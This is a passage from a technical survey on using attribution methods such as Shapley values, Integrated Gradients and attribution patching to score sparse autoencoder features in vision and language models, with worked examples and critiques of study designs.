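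The last row of the table matters for any study that passes activations through an SAE. Lim and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions lowered its accuracy from 68.25 to 64.82 per cent before they had removed any features. Error-preserving edits avoid this loss, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses one for image patches. Sharma instead measured each removal against a run with the plain reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't explain why the falls were so small. It may still explain part of the effect of blurring, because the SAE learned only from clear pictures and may reconstruct blurred ones much less accurately. The term $w_y \cdot (\bar e' - \bar e)$, where $\bar e'$ is the average error for the blurred picture, would give the part of the 4.503 fall that no dictionary feature accounts for.

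## Using attribution methods on dictionary features

An attribution method scores how much each unit contributes to an output, and a dictionary feature can serve as either the unit or the output. Researchers can treat a feature's strength as the output and score the inputs, which shows what in a picture or sentence makes the feature active. They can also score each feature's effect on a logit, which shows how much the answer depends on that feature. Ordinary input scores don't include the features. A dictionary alone lists the active features but doesn't show which inputs activated them or how they affect the output.

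Networks A and B, which both return the larger of two numbers, show what the first combination adds. At $(1, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.5 and 2.5 in both networks. Here are the Shapley values when we explain each hidden unit instead of the output:

| | A: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | A: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | B: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | B: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ |
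|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of $x_1$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Unit's activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each network adds its two units together, so an input's scores for the units sum to its score for the output. In A, $x_1$ adds 1 through the first unit and subtracts 0.5 through the second, which gives it an output score of 0.5. In B, $x_1$ has the same output score, but all of it comes through the comparison unit. The two networks therefore have identical input scores for the output but different scores for the units. In a deeper network, the unit scores wouldn't simply sum to the output score, because the later layers do more than add the units together.

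### Which patches make a feature active

Labelling a vision transformer's feature by the patches where it is most active can be misleading. Attention mixes information between patches, so the vector at one patch may depend mostly on others.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* proposes a remedy called Causal Feature Explanation. The researchers trained an SAE on each layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. They took the strength of one feature at one position as the output and used an attribution method to score every image patch. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

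One feature, labelled "despair" in the paper, was most active at a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The paper also says that this feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. An attribution map can't establish that, because both regions could also get high scores if either alone were enough to activate the feature. Covering the pills and the face in turn, and measuring the feature each time, would show whether the feature needs both.

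Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) extend the same group's work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They describe a feature whose most active patches seem arbitrary. Its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they label it "three". Pictures of two and four objects would be a good test of that label. Input attribution is especially useful for features of the class token because the token has no position in the picture, so there is no most active patch to look at.

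### What the insertion test measures

To check the maps, the researchers started from a blank picture and inserted the original patches one at a time, highest score first. A ranking is better if it makes the feature's strength recover faster. They compared ranking by activation with four attribution methods: KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and AttnLRP, which passes a score backwards through the network using rules designed for attention. AttnLRP did best, with Integrated Gradients close behind. The attribution maps generally beat the activation ranking across layers, and they helped a little even for features that were active in the right place.

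This is good evidence that the highlighted patches can activate the feature without the rest of the picture. It doesn't show that the patches are necessary, which would require deleting them from the full picture. The 2026 paper is more careful about this than the first. It calls the insertion test a proxy for sufficiency, states that it does not claim formal causal identification, and replaces "Causal" in the method's name with "Concept-Anchored".

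The test can also score the exact Shapley ranking below another ranking. Suppose a feature's strength rises by 1 if patch A or patch B is present, and by 0.6 if patch C is. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so C is added first and the strengths after each addition are 0.6, 1.6 and 1.6. Adding A first and C second would give 1, 1.6 and 1.6. The Shapley ranking scores lower because the test favors adding patches with large individual effects early. KernelSHAP's weaker result might reflect this, sampling error, or both.

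The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their maps. They found few before layer 9, all of them class-token features. The share peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. With only 100 features, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent, and the judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also not be typical, because these were Matryoshka SAEs, whose first features normally belong to the smallest of the nested dictionaries and tend to be the most general.

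Even a correct map shows only a location. If a bird's wing is both striped and brown, a map centred on the wing doesn't show which property matters. To help people see this, *From Activation to Intervention* changes a feature's strength and decodes the edited activations back into a picture. Its test used a language model to predict, from an explanation of a feature, which of two new pictures activated the feature more. Adding the decoded pictures to examples of high and low activation raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time.

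The same paper also traces class-token features back to patch features in the preceding layer, so both the output and the units being scored are dictionary features. It multiplies each patch feature's strength by the gradient of the class-token feature along that patch feature's direction, then sums the absolute values over the important patches. Steering along the highest-scoring patch features changed the class-token feature far more than steering along random active ones.

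### Which features change the output

For the second combination, let $F$ be the logit as a function of one layer's activation. A natural value function keeps the reconstruction error $e$ and the decoder's offset $c$ in place, and includes only the features in a set $S$:

$$v(S) = F\Bigl(c + e + \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j\Bigr).$$

An inactive feature has $z_j = 0$, so adding it to any set changes nothing and its score is 0. Only the active features remain as players, perhaps a few dozen out of tens of thousands.

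Researchers have applied attribution methods to dictionary features in image classifiers for some years. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats a concept's importance as an ordinary attribution score for its dictionary coefficient. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that some methods are optimal for features in the penultimate layer. The choice of method matters less there because only a linear layer remains, so removal, Shapley values, and gradient times feature strength all give the same scores when the baseline is zero. In earlier layers the scores can differ, so researchers have to test which ones predict the effect of editing the features.

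### SHAP scores for sentiment features

Xie and Al-Moubayed tried such a check on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026). They used an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 7 and film reviews from SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained two probes to predict the label from the feature strengths at the last token. The linear probe was right 76 per cent of the time. The other probe, a small MLP, was right 74 per cent of the time and used only 116 features, chosen because they were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences and had nonzero weights in the linear probe.

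They scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient times the feature's distance from its average. All three reduce to the same formula for the linear probe, so they can differ only on the MLP probe. There, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

Then they steered each of the 116 features in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the effects of steering at the last token. Signs are ignored in the correlations labelled "size" but used in those labelled "direction".

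| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SHAP gives some information about how much a feature matters, but no information detectable in the study about whether the feature pushes the answer towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's raw weights were much better at indicating direction.

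In ten random draws of 20 features, no individual correlation remained significant after correction across all the draws. The small samples probably lacked statistical power, since the average correlation in size for the linear probe was 0.264, about the same as with all 116 features.

### Why the averaged scores lose their direction

The failure on direction follows almost entirely from how the study averaged the scores. For the linear probe, with weight $w_j$, the average score of feature $j$ is

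$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar z_j^{\text{test}} - \bar z_j^{\text{background}}),$$

where the first mean is over the 2,000 test sentences and the second is over 100 background sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same collection, so the two means differ only by chance.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and is active in a tenth of all sentences, always with a strength of 1. In a sentence where it is active, its score is about $2 \times (1 - 0.1) = 1.8$, which has the right sign. If 8 of the 100 background sentences contain it, its average score across sentences is $2 \times (0.10 - 0.08) = 0.04$. If 12 do, the average is −0.04. The sign of the average is therefore close to random. The same cancellation affects SHAP for the MLP probe, because swapping an example with its baseline reverses the sign of every score.

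The averages would therefore fail to predict the direction of steering effects even for the linear probe they explain, where the effect always has the sign of $w_j$. The probe weights don't have this problem because nothing cancels.

The correlation in size may also arise because both quantities grow with feature strength. These chance differences tend to be larger for features with large and variable strengths, and the experimenters steered each feature in proportion to its typical strength. They repeated the experiment steering every feature by the same amount, but they used only 20 features, which is too few to tell whether strength explains the correlation.

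### Scores for one sentence

Scores for single sentences avoid the cancellation. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed selected the 20 features with the largest scores in that sentence (local) and the 20 with the largest average scores (global). They then ablated each feature and correlated both kinds of score with the effects of ablation.

There is an obvious confound. Many of the globally important features are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Local scores can therefore win just by reflecting which features are active, so the study repeated the comparison using active features only:

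| Probe and features | Size: local | Size: global | Direction: local | Direction: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| MLP, all candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| MLP, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Among active features, local scores were no longer better than global scores on size, and for the MLP probe they were clearly worse. Local scores were still better on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, which fits the cancellation described above.

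The gap in direction is less impressive than it looks. The local correlations are only 0.144 and 0.094, and most of the gap comes from the negative global ones. All 100 sentences share one set of global scores, so a chance pattern of signs in that set affects all of them. The study's very small p-values are calculated as if the sentences were independent, so they don't account for this.

### Inserted and deleted words

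Ordinary reviews aren't labeled with the features that ought to matter, so the study also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. The other added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The study tested whether features whose strengths changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

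Local SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions, so the model usually responded to the missing word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

But the two edits differ in other ways. The scores are for the last token, and the added clause always comes at the end of the sentence, while a deleted word can be anywhere in it. The scores are also for the edited sentence, where features that depended on the deleted word may already be inactive and therefore have small scores.

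The global scores did exactly as well on insertions (0.792), even though they are the same for every sentence. A fixed ranking can succeed only if mostly the same features change each time, which is likely when every added clause begins with "it was". So the result doesn't show that SHAP located the sentiment in a particular sentence. Reversing the insertion pairs, so that the edit removes the final clause, would test whether the asymmetry comes from deletion itself or from the word's position.

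### Agreement between methods

In this study, agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence at best that a ranking is trustworthy, because the methods all explain the same probe, use the same background sentences, and depend on the probe's weights or gradients. With the linear probe, the algebra guarantees that they agree perfectly, yet their correlation with the direction of steering is −0.054.

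Agreement between attribution methods can rule out some errors, but not errors the methods share. If KernelSHAP matches exact Shapley values, for example, its sampling error is small, but both may still use an unsuitable baseline or be applied to the wrong function.

### Probe and model as different functions

The scores may well explain the wrong function here, because they explain a probe trained on people's labels, whereas steering measures GPT-2's preference between two words. The researchers chose this comparison to test whether the scores carry any information about the language model. But a low correlation could mean either that SHAP describes the probe badly or that the probe and GPT-2 depend on different features.

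To separate these explanations, we could compute scores for both functions, apply the same edits, and measure both outputs:

| Scores explain | Effect measured on the probe | Effect measured on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The probe | Tests SHAP on the probe | The published comparison |
| GPT-2 | Tests whether GPT-2's scores carry over to the probe | Tests SHAP on GPT-2 |

If SHAP did well wherever the scores and effects concern the same function but badly in the published comparison, the poor result would come from a mismatch between the two functions. If it also did badly on the probe, the scores would be at fault. The comparison should use single-sentence scores and the same edits and token positions throughout. Token position can affect the result. When the researchers steered every token instead of only the last, SHAP's correlation in size for the MLP probe fell from 0.279 to 0.210 and was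 no longer significant.

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses a similar design, but with gradients instead of SHAP. It ranks SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely their directions match a truthfulness probe, then ranks the same features by the average gradient of the model's "True" logit minus its "False" logit. Only 11 to 14 per cent of the top features appear in both rankings.

They then ablated sets of features and measured the changes in the model's answer and the probe's output. Ablating features near the top of both rankings flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on the number removed. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it in about 6 per cent of cases, and ablating random features flipped it in 1 per cent. The probe's output shifted more when the probe-only features were ablated (a relative shift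 of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). The probe and the model therefore depend on partly different features.

Some of that gap arises because the first ranking ignores how active each feature is. Ablating the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe flipped 6.1 per cent of answers, compared with 17.6 per cent for 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's output, which takes activity into account. A probe can therefore be a better guide to the model than its weights alone suggest.

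### Scores from the model's own output

Guo and colleagues ask how far a probe can be from the model even if we train it to predict the model's own output. They compare the change that a linear probe implies for an edit, $\rho$, with the edit's first-order effect on the model:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\bigr],$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is the change to the activation $h$. They prove that $\rho - \alpha$ splits exactly into three parts:

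- The slope that the probe fits across many prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity near each one.
- In the data, a feature varies together with other parts of the activation, while the edit changes only the feature.
- The size of an edit can vary from prompt to prompt along with the model's sensitivity to it, as happens when we ablate a feature that is rarely active.

The second part explains the earlier example, in which two numbers are always equal but the head uses only one. A probe on the unused number suggests that changing it will change the output, but it doesn't.

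The tests covered four pairs of a language model and an SAE, with GPT-2 among the models. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, against 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe scored below 50 per cent partly because it used only the last token. It therefore predicted zero effect for features that were active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Still, the result is strong evidence that scores computed from the model's own output can predict the direction of a feature's effect, at least in these tasks.

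Gradients become less reliable for larger edits. When Guo and colleagues steered each feature by its maximum observed strength, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent of the features chosen by one selection method. At five times that strength, this rose to 65 to 74 per cent.

Attribution patching, a common method for scoring internal parts, uses the same approximation. Marks and colleagues write the estimated effect of changing a feature's strength from its value on one example to its value on another as

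$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\bigl(z_j^{\text{other}} - z_j\bigr).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. In Pythia-70M, it was accurate for most SAE features but too small in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values, as in Integrated Gradients, gave much more accurate estimates there. The estimates can be worse for other units, such as connections between components. For these, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average.

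Attribution scores for dictionary features can be computed without changing the model's output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \hat x - \mathrm{sg}(\hat x)$, where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\mathrm{sg}(\hat x)$ has the same value but is treated as a constant when computing gradients. The last two terms cancel, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the output, but the gradient still passes through the features. The scores therefore describe the output of the unmodified model.

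### Effects on the next layer's features

Researchers who build circuits also score features by their effect on features in the next layer. Kim and colleagues compared attribution methods for this purpose in an image classifier, ResNet50, and found that Integrated Gradients did best. (They used a clustering method instead of an SAE, because it reconstructed most layers more accurately.)

With a TopK SAE, a gradient can miss most of the change that an edit causes in feature strengths. Suppose $k = 1$ and two features in the next layer have encoder scores of 5.0 and 4.9. The SAE keeps the first and sets the second to 0. If an edit lowers the first score to 4.8, the SAE keeps the second feature instead, and the strengths go from $(5.0, 0)$ to $(0, 4.9)$. The gradient is computed with the selection held fixed, so it predicts $(4.8, 0)$.

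Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public SAEs and found that removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in feature strengths.

Li's correction adds the predicted change to every encoder score and then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li decoded the feature strengths and put them back into the model, the corrected strengths predicted the change in its choice of verb form less accurately than the uncorrected ones. When features suddenly enter or leave the SAE's selection, the decoded activation changes more than the model's own activation,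 which changes more smoothly.
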